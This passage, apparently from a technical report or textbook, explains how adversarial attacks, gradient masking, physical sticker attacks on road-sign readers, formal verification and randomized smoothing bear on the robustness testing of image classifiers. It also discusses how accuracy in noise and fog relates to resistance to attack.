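| adversarial training with PGD | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| adversarial interpolation | 90.3 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 | 68.7 |
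| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

Each of the four attacks performs poorly against at least one defence. A tester who ran only Square Attack would have rated Jacobian regularisation the best defence in the table, but the other attacks break it almost completely. FAB found no errors in the k-winners-take-all network beyond those the network already made on unaltered images.

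Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for 8. For the remaining network, it came within 0.03 points of the original result, which had taken 180 restarts. They also tested nine networks that use randomness, so the same image can get different answers on different runs. For these, they averaged the gradient over 20 runs before each attack step, and seven of the nine scored more than 10 points below the published figure.

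Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not the strongest possible one. The differences between PGD and AutoAttack results remain large enough to matter on more recent networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy on ImageNet photographs under 100-step PGD and under AutoAttack. For the eleven weakest networks in one group of 17, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. AutoAttack also reversed the ranking of two networks. One kept 48.4% accuracy under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while the other kept 46.0% and 43.1%.

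### Defences that hide the gradient

A defence can make PGD fail without making errors any rarer. PGD goes where the gradient points, and if the gradient is missing, random or wrong, the search wanders while the misread images stay as close to the original as before. Researchers call this hiding, masking or obfuscating the gradient. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, distinguishes three ways in which it happens:

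- The defence includes an operation without a usable gradient. Rounding pixel values is an example, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value as it was.
- The defence changes the image or the network at random, so the gradient differs from run to run.
- The defence passes its output through a network again and again, and over so many stages the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit.

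The textbook case comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients. They developed a technique against each of the three kinds of hidden gradient, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. For example, if a defence includes an operation without a gradient, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but uses a smooth approximation of that operation when working backwards.

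Testers can often detect a weak search without knowing which defence they face, because some results are impossible if the search works properly.

An attack that keeps the best image it has found cannot do worse by taking more steps. If one large step finds more errors than a hundred small ones, the gradient is probably pointing the search in the wrong direction.

An attack with no limit on how much it may change an image should always succeed, because it can replace a stop sign with a picture of a yield sign. Accuracy should collapse at much smaller limits too. With a limit of 128 steps, the search could turn every photograph into the same plain grey. A classifier has to give identical images the same answer, so on a test with ten equally common classes it could then be right at most 10% of the time. If accuracy is still 40% after the tester's search, the search is faulty.

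*Random noise should never do better than the search*, because the search could have found any random change within the limit. The same holds for any attack that uses less information than PGD. In the table above, Square Attack, which ignores gradients, left the k-winners-take-all network with 20.4% accuracy, while the gradient attacks left it with 32.3% or more. This gap is a sign of a hidden gradient. The 18.5% accuracy left by all four attacks together was still too high, and thirty restarts of Square Attack plus one more run of Auto-PGD later lowered it to 7.4%.

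A search that fails any of these checks is too weak, but one that passes them all may still miss errors. The checks catch gross faults but not a search that stops slightly short of the worst image. To address this, testers can use an adaptive attack, in which they study the particular defence and design the search around it. Since 2025, adaptive attacks have continued to break newer defences, including some for language models, that had looked strong against standard tests.

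### Where the scores stand

RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, tests every network with AutoAttack and replaces the result when someone reports a stronger attack. Its best CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and 73.71% when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 steps. An ordinary network scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The 2017 network that first used PGD for adversarial training scores 44.04% under attack.

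The leading network dates from 2024 and was still first in the ranking used for *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues describe it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and built it using 300 million synthetic training images. From how scores grow with data and network size, they predict that robust accuracy on this test will level off at about 90%. They also showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled the network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. The attack had changed some of those images so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a failure under attack is not always a classifier error, even with a limit this small.

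*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all the defended networks in the ranking with undefended ones. The table shows averages in per cent. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last column gives the difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, from undefended networks of the same or a closely related design.

| Images | Limit | Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy against undefended |
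|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −8.5 |

Even on the easiest of these sets, the average defended network fails on nearly half of the images under attack, and the defense also lowers its accuracy on clean images.

Bunzel names a different network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. The difference comes from adaptive attacks. This network is the 73.71% one with an added operation, MeanSparse, that removes small variations in the network's internal signals. MeanSparse seems to add 1.6 points, but when testers adapted the attack to it, the score dropped to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without it. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse raised the score of RobustBench's best network from 42.67% to 44.78% under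 AutoAttack, but the score under the adapted attack was 42.25%. Another defence in the CIFAR-10 ranking fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers also tried image changes they had worked out on the network it was built from.

None of these networks classifies road signs, so the ranking is useful to a car maker mainly for choosing a training method. The maker then has to rerun the test on its own classifier.

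### Testing with signs on the road

Physical tests measure how well an attack works when the attacker can alter the sign but not the camera's image directly. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers worked in 100% of photographs taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car. However, their classifier only had to identify a sign, while a self-driving car must first find the sign in the scene.

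Attacks can also work on commercial products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car's system in real driving, although the team did not know the system's internal workings. It was unclear how far this extended to other cars until Wang and colleagues tested printed signs on four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years.

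Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed-limit signs, making five pairs of car and sign. The team took three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector and prepared each on two public detection networks, because the carmakers' own networks are secret. That gave the 30 combinations, 28 of which had no effect. The team ran each combination three times on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour and from about 50 metres away. The cars read every unaltered sign in every run.

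The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred the same attacks from one research network to another. The published rates also did not predict which attacks would work on the cars. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed against all four cars, and one of the two successes came from the method with the lowest, 18.9%. Both successes were against the same car's reading of stop signs, and no attack succeeded against its reading of speed-limit signs.

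Wang and colleagues looked for the reason by showing each car a sign for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute and then driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. Suppose the approach contains m moments at which such a car might detect the sign, and the attack works at each with probability f, independently of the others. To hide a sign, the attack has to work every time, while a false sign has to fool the car only once. Then

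chance of hiding a sign = f^m
chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f)^m

With f = 50% and m = 5, an attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and plants a false one 97% of the time. Published attack tests had usually averaged success over all video frames, which would give 50% in both cases.

The team then measured the three methods again, each on a research network the attacker had full access to. The table gives the percentage of frames in which a stop sign stayed hidden at each distance. RP2 comes from Eykholt and colleagues, and SIB and FTE come from later teams. The last row accounts for the memory and is averaged over a range of speeds and detection times.

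| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8 | 82.0 | 13.6 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4 | 99.2 | 3.1 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9 | 100 | 47.8 |
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
| Average | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| With memory | 6.6 | 45.1 | 5.2 |

RP2 hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but fails to hide it between 5 and 10 metres, which is enough for a car that remembers signs it has detected. Memory cannot fully explain the cars' resistance, though, because the car that showed no memory also withstood every attack on it. Preparing the stickers on other networks probably made the attacks much less effective, but Wang and colleagues could not inspect the cars' systems to find out more.

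The cars' good result has three limits, apart from the attacker's lack of access.

Each combination was run only three times. An attack that works 63% of the time will fail three times in a row about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so three failures do not rule out a success rate of 63%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. Wang and colleagues point out that each run gives a car several chances to detect the sign, and that the results never varied within a combination, so the true rates are probably much lower. They stopped at three runs because each car already took more than two hours, and thirty runs would have taken at least ten hours, with the light changing throughout.

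The low test speed gave the cars more chances to detect the sign. The number of chances is the distance over which the sign is visible divided by the distance the car travels during one detection. If the sign is visible for 30 metres and a detection takes one second, a car at 5 miles per hour gets about 13 chances, and a car at 30 miles per hour gets about 2. A sticker that prevents detection 70% of the time at each chance would hide the sign for the whole approach about 1% of the time at 5 miles per hour and 45% of the time at 30. The formula is only a model, but it is a good reason to repeat the test on a track at normal speeds.

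The test also covered only attacks that hide signs. With full access, SIB had a 45.1% chance of hiding a stop sign and an 87.6% chance of making a false one appear. For RP2, the chances were 6.6% and 98.2%. SIB patterns prepared on another network had chances of 12.4% and 64.2%. Nobody tried the false signs on the four cars, so the cars' resistance to hiding attacks is no evidence that they would ignore a false sign.

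### Distance, angle and weather

For a sticker attack to work, the camera has to capture the sticker's pattern. If the camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a sticker 5 centimetres wide takes up about 8 pixels when the sign is 10 metres away and fewer than 2 at 50 metres, where any fine detail is blurred together. From another lane, the sticker looks even narrower and its shape is distorted. Sun and shade shift the printed colours, and fog weakens the contrast of both the stickers and the letters. Any of these effects can make a pattern that fools the classifier in one photograph fail in the next.

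A test that leaves these effects out overstates the danger. If someone photographs a doctored sign straight on under studio lamps, a 100% attack success rate is weak evidence of how the attack would work on a car on a wet road. Testers therefore drive past the sign in each lane, at normal speeds, and in several kinds of light and weather, starting from the distance at which the car must first read it. They record the attack's success separately for each condition.

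Separate figures for each kind of weather matter because an average would hide attacks that work only in some conditions. A sticker that works only on dry afternoons is still a threat if it stays up for a month, and an attacker who uses shadow or projected light can wait for the right hour. Fog can also help the attacker by bringing the classifier so close to an error that a weak sticker is enough to cause one. Wang and colleagues had to test their stickers in sunshine alone to keep the results comparable, so their tests could not detect this effect.

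### What a pass proves

A successful attack gives a definite result because the testers have an image or sign that the system misreads, and anyone can check it, including whether a person would still give it the original label. If the attack fails, the testers know only that this search, with its particular budget and number of steps and restarts, found nothing. The k-winners-take-all network's measured accuracy under attack fell from 52.4% to 18.5% and then to 7.4% as the searches improved, although the network itself did not change.

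When an attack search finds no errors, no formula converts that result into an upper limit on the failure rate. The 3/n rule works for fog because the test images are a fair sample of it. Attack testers search where they expect errors, so the inputs they leave untested are not a random sample. They can only describe how thoroughly they searched. If a skilled team finds nothing after three months with full access to the network and its defences, that is much stronger evidence than an overnight run of AutoAttack that finds nothing.

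Formal verification gives a guarantee by covering all permitted changes at once. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the part of the 24029 standard on these methods, describes three stages. Engineers model the network mathematically, express the requirement in mathematical terms, and run a program that returns "either a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result". The requirement might be that the network keeps the label "stop" for one particular photograph as long as no pixel value changes by more than 8 steps.

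Some verifiers work with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a toy network has two internal values, u and v, that both equal the brightness x of one pixel, which may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The network answers "stop" as long as u − v + 0.15 is above zero. Since u and v are always equal, the result is always 0.15 and the answer is always "stop". A verifier that tracks only the range of each value doesn't use that equality. It combines the lowest u, 0.4, with the highest v, 0.6, gets −0.05, and can't reach a verdict. If it then splits the range of x into 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6, the lowest result it computes for each half is 0.05. Both are above zero, which proves that the network answers "stop" over the whole range.

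Splitting is also why verification is difficult for large networks. Halving the range of every pixel value in a 32-by-32 color image would produce 2^3,072 pieces. Practical verifiers split only where it helps, but the work still grows quickly, and according to the standard, formal methods can be hard to scale.

Where verification works, it can show how much further a stronger attack could lower a network's accuracy, which attack tests leave open. One small network on CIFAR-10 has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24%, and RobustBench lists 32.64% for it under attack. The true figure must lie between the two, a gap of 40 images out of the 10,000 in the test set. For a network that reads handwritten digits, with each pixel changed by up to 30% of the brightness range, Croce and Hein report 93.32% proved and 93.96% under AutoAttack.

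On CIFAR-10, the verified network has only five layers and classifies just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which is lower than the 73.71% that the stronger network achieves under attack. The ranking lists no proved accuracy for the stronger network. Randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an image, can give guarantees for larger networks, but they hold with a stated probability, not with certainty.

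A proof holds only for the changes the engineers specified and the photographs they checked, so a new photograph of the same sign needs a new proof. It covers the mathematical model of the network, but not faults in the camera or in the software that finds the sign. Most importantly, it applies only to changes within the stated size limit. A proof that no change of up to 8 steps per pixel value can alter the reading of a stop sign doesn't cover a black sticker, which may change a few hundred values by 150 steps each and leave the rest unchanged.

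## Does passing one test predict passing the other?

A proof that small changes cannot alter how a classifier reads a stop sign could also be evidence about how it handles fog and stickers, if classifiers that resist one kind of change tend to resist the others. For random noise, performance is mathematically linked to resistance to attack, but mostly in one direction. A classifier that often fails in noise must also make errors that an attacker can cause with small changes, but one that rarely fails in noise may make them too. For fog and other bad conditions, the evidence for a link comes from experiments, and in some of these the same training improved performance on one test and worsened it on the other.

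### A flat boundary

The simplest classifier, a linear one, multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds the results and outputs "stop" if the total exceeds a threshold. In the space of all images, the boundary between "stop" and the other outputs is then flat, like a plane, and the error set for a photograph of a stop sign is everything on the far side. Let D be the distance from the photograph to this boundary.

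Gaussian noise changes every pixel value by an independent random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Most of the change runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect. Only the part at right angles to it counts, and this part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixel values the image has. The classifier errs when that part exceeds D, so its error rate in noise, μ, is

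μ = Φ(−D/σ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Solving for D gives the distance to the nearest error:

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues work through an example with a 1% error rate in noise of size σ = 0.1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. The distance to a typical noisy copy is σ times the square root of the number of pixel values, or 5.54 for an image with 3,072 values. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change less than a twentieth as large as the noise that causes one error in a hundred. On the usual scale of 255 steps, the attacker needs to shift each pixel value by about one step, while the noise shifts a typical value by about 25.

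The gap comes from the number of values in an image. If an image had only three, typical noise would move it a distance of 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. With 3,072 values, noise spreads its change over thousands of directions that don't affect the result, while an attacker puts the whole change into the one direction that causes the error.

Reducing the error rate in noise moves the nearest error away only slowly. For a linear classifier and σ = 0.1:

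| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| one in a million | 0.48 |
| one in 10¹⁵ | 0.79 |

The error rate on random noise would have to fall to about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ for the nearest error to be as far away as typical noise, a distance of 5.54. No feasible test could confirm a rate that low by sampling random noise.

### Boundaries that bend

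Neural networks have curved decision boundaries. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) calculates how curved a boundary can be before the relationship fails. If the boundary is flat enough, the distance an image must move in a random direction before the classifier's answer changes is roughly √d times the distance to the nearest error, where d is the number of pixel values. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 400 for the ImageNet photographs in the paper's tests.

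They also studied an attacker who can change the image only by combining m randomly chosen directions out of d. The smallest successful change is then about √(d/m) times the distance to the nearest error. With all d directions the factor is 1, as in the ordinary attack. With 1% of them it is 10, so the attacker still needs a far smaller change than random noise does.

The boundary is "flat enough" if, at every point, the largest ball that touches it there and fits entirely on one side has a large enough radius. A smaller ball means a sharper bend. For an attacker with 1% of the directions, the theorem requires every such radius to be at least 500 times the distance to the nearest error.

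This is hard to measure in a real network, so Fawzi and colleagues checked the prediction instead. They took four image classifiers, two small and two large, and searched for the smallest successful change to each of 1,000 images, first in all directions and then in a random subset. When they limited the search to 1% of the directions, the change had to be 10.4 to 11.0 times as large on average, depending on the network, compared with a predicted 10. In a separate demonstration, they allowed only changes made up of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, and a combination too faint to see made a network label the picture "pineapple".

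The factor of 10 is only a rough guide to sticker attacks, because the directions available to an attacker putting printed stickers on a stop sign are not a random subset. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to other random disturbances, including noise that affects only some pixels, rounding errors and noise correlated between pixels, but not to fog.

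### What holds for every classifier

One part of the link needs no assumption about the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is a theorem about regions of space and the share of a bell-shaped cloud of points that falls inside them. Ford and colleagues apply it to the cloud of noisy copies around a single photograph. If the classifier misreads a share μ of these copies, and μ is below one half, then

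median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The right-hand side is the same as for the linear classifier because, of all error sets that contain 1% of the cloud, one with a flat boundary stays farthest from the other points. Many small pockets or a rounded lump containing the same share would lie closer to more of them. So if any classifier misreads 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error. For half of them to be more than 0.5 away, the classifier would have to misread fewer than three copies in ten million.

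The theorem has two limits that matter to testers. It applies to noisy copies, not to the clean photograph, which could be some distance from any error. It also gives only a maximum distance to the nearest error. A low error rate in noise raises that maximum but doesn't guarantee that errors are far away, because a thin region of misread images can pass close to every noisy copy while containing almost none of them.

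Because the theorem leaves this open, Ford and colleagues measured where the errors of real networks lie. They used three networks for CIFAR-10 (one with ordinary training, one trained on noisy images and one adversarially trained) and two for ImageNet (one with ordinary training and one trained on noisy images). For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For a linear classifier, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level, and most images came close to this ratio. The adversarially trained network differed most, with errors farther away than the ratio predicts.

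The prediction can be rough for a single image. With noise at σ = 0.08, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of an ImageNet panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the nearest image with that label should be 0.246 from the original. A search for that label found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an image classified as an indri, a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for a poodle.

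In a second comparison, they drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran PGD from every copy. For all five networks, the median distance to the errors PGD found was close to the maximum that the theorem allows. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true medians may be somewhat lower. Even so, these networks could not move their errors much farther from noisy images without making fewer errors in noise. Ford and colleagues found that most of the benefit of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 came from such a reduction.

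It is hard to make a network accurate on new noisy images by training on noise alone. A CIFAR-10 network trained on images with noise of up to σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise.

The link also gives testers a quick check on a claimed defence. Ford and colleagues ran a noise test on several published ImageNet defences that hide the gradient, such as JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If a defence seems to move errors much farther away but leaves the error rate in noise unchanged, it has probably only made the errors harder for an attack to find. The check can mislead, though. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits became more resistant to small changes without getting better in noise, because its decision boundary is far from flat.

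### Turning noise accuracy into a guarantee

If attacks succeed because a classifier makes errors in noise, a designer can use accuracy in noise as a defence. Randomized smoothing does this. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start with any base classifier and add Gaussian noise to many copies of the image. The smoothed classifier returns the answer that the base classifier gives most often. They prove how much an attacker can change the image without changing that answer.

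Suppose the base classifier answers "stop" for 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph, at σ = 0.25. The argument runs as follows:

1. The attacker changes the photograph by some amount δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the old and new clouds overlap.
2. The designer knows only that 99% of the old cloud gets the answer "stop". The other 1% could be anywhere, so the proof assumes the worst place for it, which is where the new cloud is densest compared with the old one. That place is the far end of the old cloud in the direction of the move, behind a flat boundary at right angles to it.
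3. In this worst case, the share of "stop" answers in the new cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. A change of 0.3 leaves 87% of the votes for "stop", and a change of 0.58 leaves 50%.
4. "Stop" therefore wins the vote as long as the change is smaller than 0.58.

In general, if p is the share of votes for the winner and p is above one half, the guaranteed radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

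This is the linear formula again, with p = 1 − μ. For a linear classifier it gives the exact distance to the nearest error, and for a smoothed classifier it gives the minimum distance an attacker must cover. The base classifier may still have errors much closer to the photograph, but they are too few to win the vote. The designer can get a slightly larger radius if the runner-up's share of the votes is also known.

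Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 new ones to find a lower limit on p. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure gives no answer. With these settings, the chance that it reports too large a radius is at most 0.1%. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap only to about 4.35σ.

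They trained the base networks on noisy images, because an ordinary network labels such images poorly, and then certified 500 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of photographs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that holds out to at least the stated radius.

| Radius | Correct and guaranteed (%) | Correct without attack (%) | Best noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
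| 0.5 | 49 | 67 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the picture. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. Classifying one without a certificate, using 100 noisy copies, took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer 12% of the time. With 10,000 copies, it declined 1% of the time.

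These radii are small compared with the changes made by most attacks in this field. They limit the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. A 224 by 224 photograph has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 allows every value to change at once by only a third of a step. The usual ImageNet test allows each value to change by 4 steps, for a total of about 6 on this measure. A black sticker that covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each of their values by 150 steps comes to about 10, and fog that brightens every value by 50 steps comes to about 76. All three are well beyond the largest radius in the table. Cohen and colleagues also proved that Gaussian smoothing can't guarantee a larger radius without more knowledge of the base classifier, because for any larger change, some base classifier with the same vote shares would lead to a different smoothed answer.

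An attacker can still do some damage within the radius. They can push the vote towards an even split so that the classifier declines to answer, and a car that gets no answer at a junction has to brake or hand over to the driver. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, so a smoothed classifier that misreads a sign will keep misreading it throughout the radius. Nor does the guarantee protect against an attacker who swaps the sign or overwrites the classifier's output.

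### Training for one test and taking the other

Smoothing changes the classifier, but a maker who keeps an ordinary network wants to know whether training it for one test also helps with the other. The largest comparison of this kind is *PRBench*, for which Zhang and colleagues trained 229 networks of ten designs on seven image datasets and measured each network's accuracy under attack and in random noise. The table gives results in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Strong noise changes each pixel value by a random amount of up to 0.12 (about 31 steps), and weak noise by up to 0.03 (about 8 steps). The two noise columns count only images that the network classified correctly without noise.

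| Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Weak noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 |
| with uniform random noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 70.48 |
| adversarial, with PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 |
| hybrid | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 95.46 |

Adversarial training improved both results for most networks in the benchmark. Training on random noise improved accuracy in noise but left the network defenceless against attack. The hybrid method is designed for noise but borrows from adversarial training. It runs PGD from many starting points, picks the misread image with the largest region of other misread images around it, and trains on that. It was the only method designed for noise that also held up well against attack, but it took 160 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 3 for plain noise training.

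Another method trains on the worst few of many random draws. A model trained this way had 33.45% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but zero under a different attack with the same number of steps.

The formula for flat boundaries explains much of this asymmetry. Random noise of up to 0.03 per value has a standard deviation of about 0.017. At the noise-trained network's error rate of 0.88%, a flat boundary would lie about 0.04 from the image. An attacker who can change each value by the same 0.03 can move the image by as much as 1.66, about 40 times as far. If a network withstands that attacker on a given image, its errors lie so far from that image that random noise of the same size will practically never reach them. A 99% score in noise, however, is far from enough to ensure resistance to attack.

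The comparison favors adversarial training in one respect, because the noise scores leave out images that a network misclassified before noise was added, so they don't penalize low accuracy on clean images. Multiplying each noise score by the network's accuracy on clean images gives a rough share of all images classified correctly. In weak noise, that share is about 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. In strong noise, the ordinary network drops to 45% and the adversarially trained one to 80%. A third network, trained on Gaussian noise, also reaches 80% in strong noise and classifies 93.32% of clean images correctly. A developer who cares about random noise but not attackers could reasonably choose that network over the adversarially trained one.

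### Noise is not fog

*PRBench* tested random noise, which is only one kind of disturbance. Ford and colleagues ran their networks on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, the standard set of generated disturbances, and on its CIFAR-10 version. Both adversarial training and training on noise raised average accuracy over all corruptions. Adversarial training helped more with blur, and noise training helped more with noise. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, averaged over five severities.

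| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 |
| frosted-glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 |
| pixelation | 42.8 | 51.8 |
| brightness | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| fog | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 |

The network became much better at classifying noisy images and worse at classifying images with fog or low contrast. Adversarial training had the same side effect on CIFAR-10. When contrast was reduced most severely, the adversarially trained network classified 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

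A likely reason is that a network can reduce noise, but not fog, by averaging neighbouring pixels. If random noise shifts each pixel value by about 25 steps, the average over a patch of 10 by 10 pixels is off by only about 2.5. Fog shifts all the pixels in a patch the same way, so averaging removes none of it. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail then has less information to use when fog also weakens the broad contrast between a sign's letters and its background.

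Even the gain on noisy images depended on how the images were stored. Ford and colleagues first added the noise in memory, just before the network processed each image. When they used the public version of the test set, which stores the noisy images as compressed JPEG files, the noise-trained network's lead in Gaussian noise shrank from 27 points to 4. At the highest severity, its accuracy was 57% on the uncompressed images and 10% on the compressed ones, although a person can hardly tell them apart and nobody chose the compression to cause errors. A good score on one version of a noise test may therefore not carry over to another version, let alone to an attack.

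### When the two measures come apart

If both kinds of failure came from a generally weak network, weakening a network should lower both scores. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They forced all the information in a network through a narrow stage just before the network computes its scores for the ten classes, and varied the width of that stage from ten numbers down to two. They measured accuracy on clean images, on images with 15 common corruptions, and under a PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 2 steps.

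| Numbers in the narrow stage | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |

Accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2% but stayed between 85% and 87% of accuracy on clean images. Accuracy under attack was low from the start and hardly changed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to attack doesn't simply come from a lack of capacity.

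The evidence for that is weaker than it looks in the table, because a score of 13.8% cannot fall much. The experiment does show that two networks can differ by 27 points on corrupted images but by only 2 under attack, so ranking networks by the first score can be of little help in predicting the second.

Networks often represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap, and pushing the signal for one class also moves the signals for others. Researchers call this superposition. An attacker can combine these side effects into a single push towards the wrong answer. In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best direction for such a push and compared it with the changes found by the attack method PGD. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the match was 0.92 to 0.97. A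 random direction scored 0.00, which is why noise rarely causes errors through this overlap. When these networks had as many internal dimensions as classes, the directions did not overlap, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The team presents superposition as one sufficient cause of weakness against attack among several.

### When the surroundings change

A disturbance can also be a change in which things usually appear together. Suppose that in 95% of training photographs, stop signs stand in front of buildings and speed-limit signs in front of fields. A network may learn to use the background as a clue to the sign, and it will then do badly in a region where the two are unrelated. Earlier work found that adversarial training can make this worse by pushing a network to rely more on such misleading clues.

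Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when this happens in a simplified setting. Each artificial example has two features. One always matches the label, as the shape of the sign would, and the other, like the background, matches it only most of the time. They fitted a linear classifier, computed small changes to the data that work against it, and fitted a second classifier to the changed data. They then tested both classifiers on data in which the second feature matches the label half the time.

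The result depends on how the test measures the size of a change, how strong the misleading pattern is and how easy each feature is to learn. When the summed squared changes were limited, as in smoothing, training on changed data mostly lowered accuracy after the shift. When each value had its own limit, as in the usual PGD test, this training could raise accuracy if the misleading pattern was moderately strong, or if it was very strong but the reliable feature was easier to learn. Both kinds of training could lower accuracy when the background was a strong clue and easier to learn than the reliable feature.

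The way the attack changes the features under each limit suggests why. Under the limit on summed squares, the attack alters each feature in proportion to the weight the classifier gives it. If the classifier relies mainly on the sign's shape, the attack mainly blurs the shape, and the second classifier relies on the background instead. Under the limit on each value, the attack alters both features by the same amount, which weakens the less distinct one more.

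The team repeated the experiment with standard adversarial training, in which the attack adapts at every training step, and got matching results. Both experiments used linear classifiers and artificial data with two values per example, because nobody has a good way to measure how easy each feature of a real photograph is to learn. The results give makers of sign-reading systems a reason to retest adversarially trained networks on photographs from new regions, but they don't show how much accuracy might change.

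### Which results carry over

Failure under random noise is the result that best predicts failure under attack. If a classifier misreads 1% of noisy copies of its test images, testers can expect an attacker who controls the image file to find errors with changes much smaller than the noise. Without running an elaborate search for attacks, they can reject the classifier for uses where an attacker has that control.

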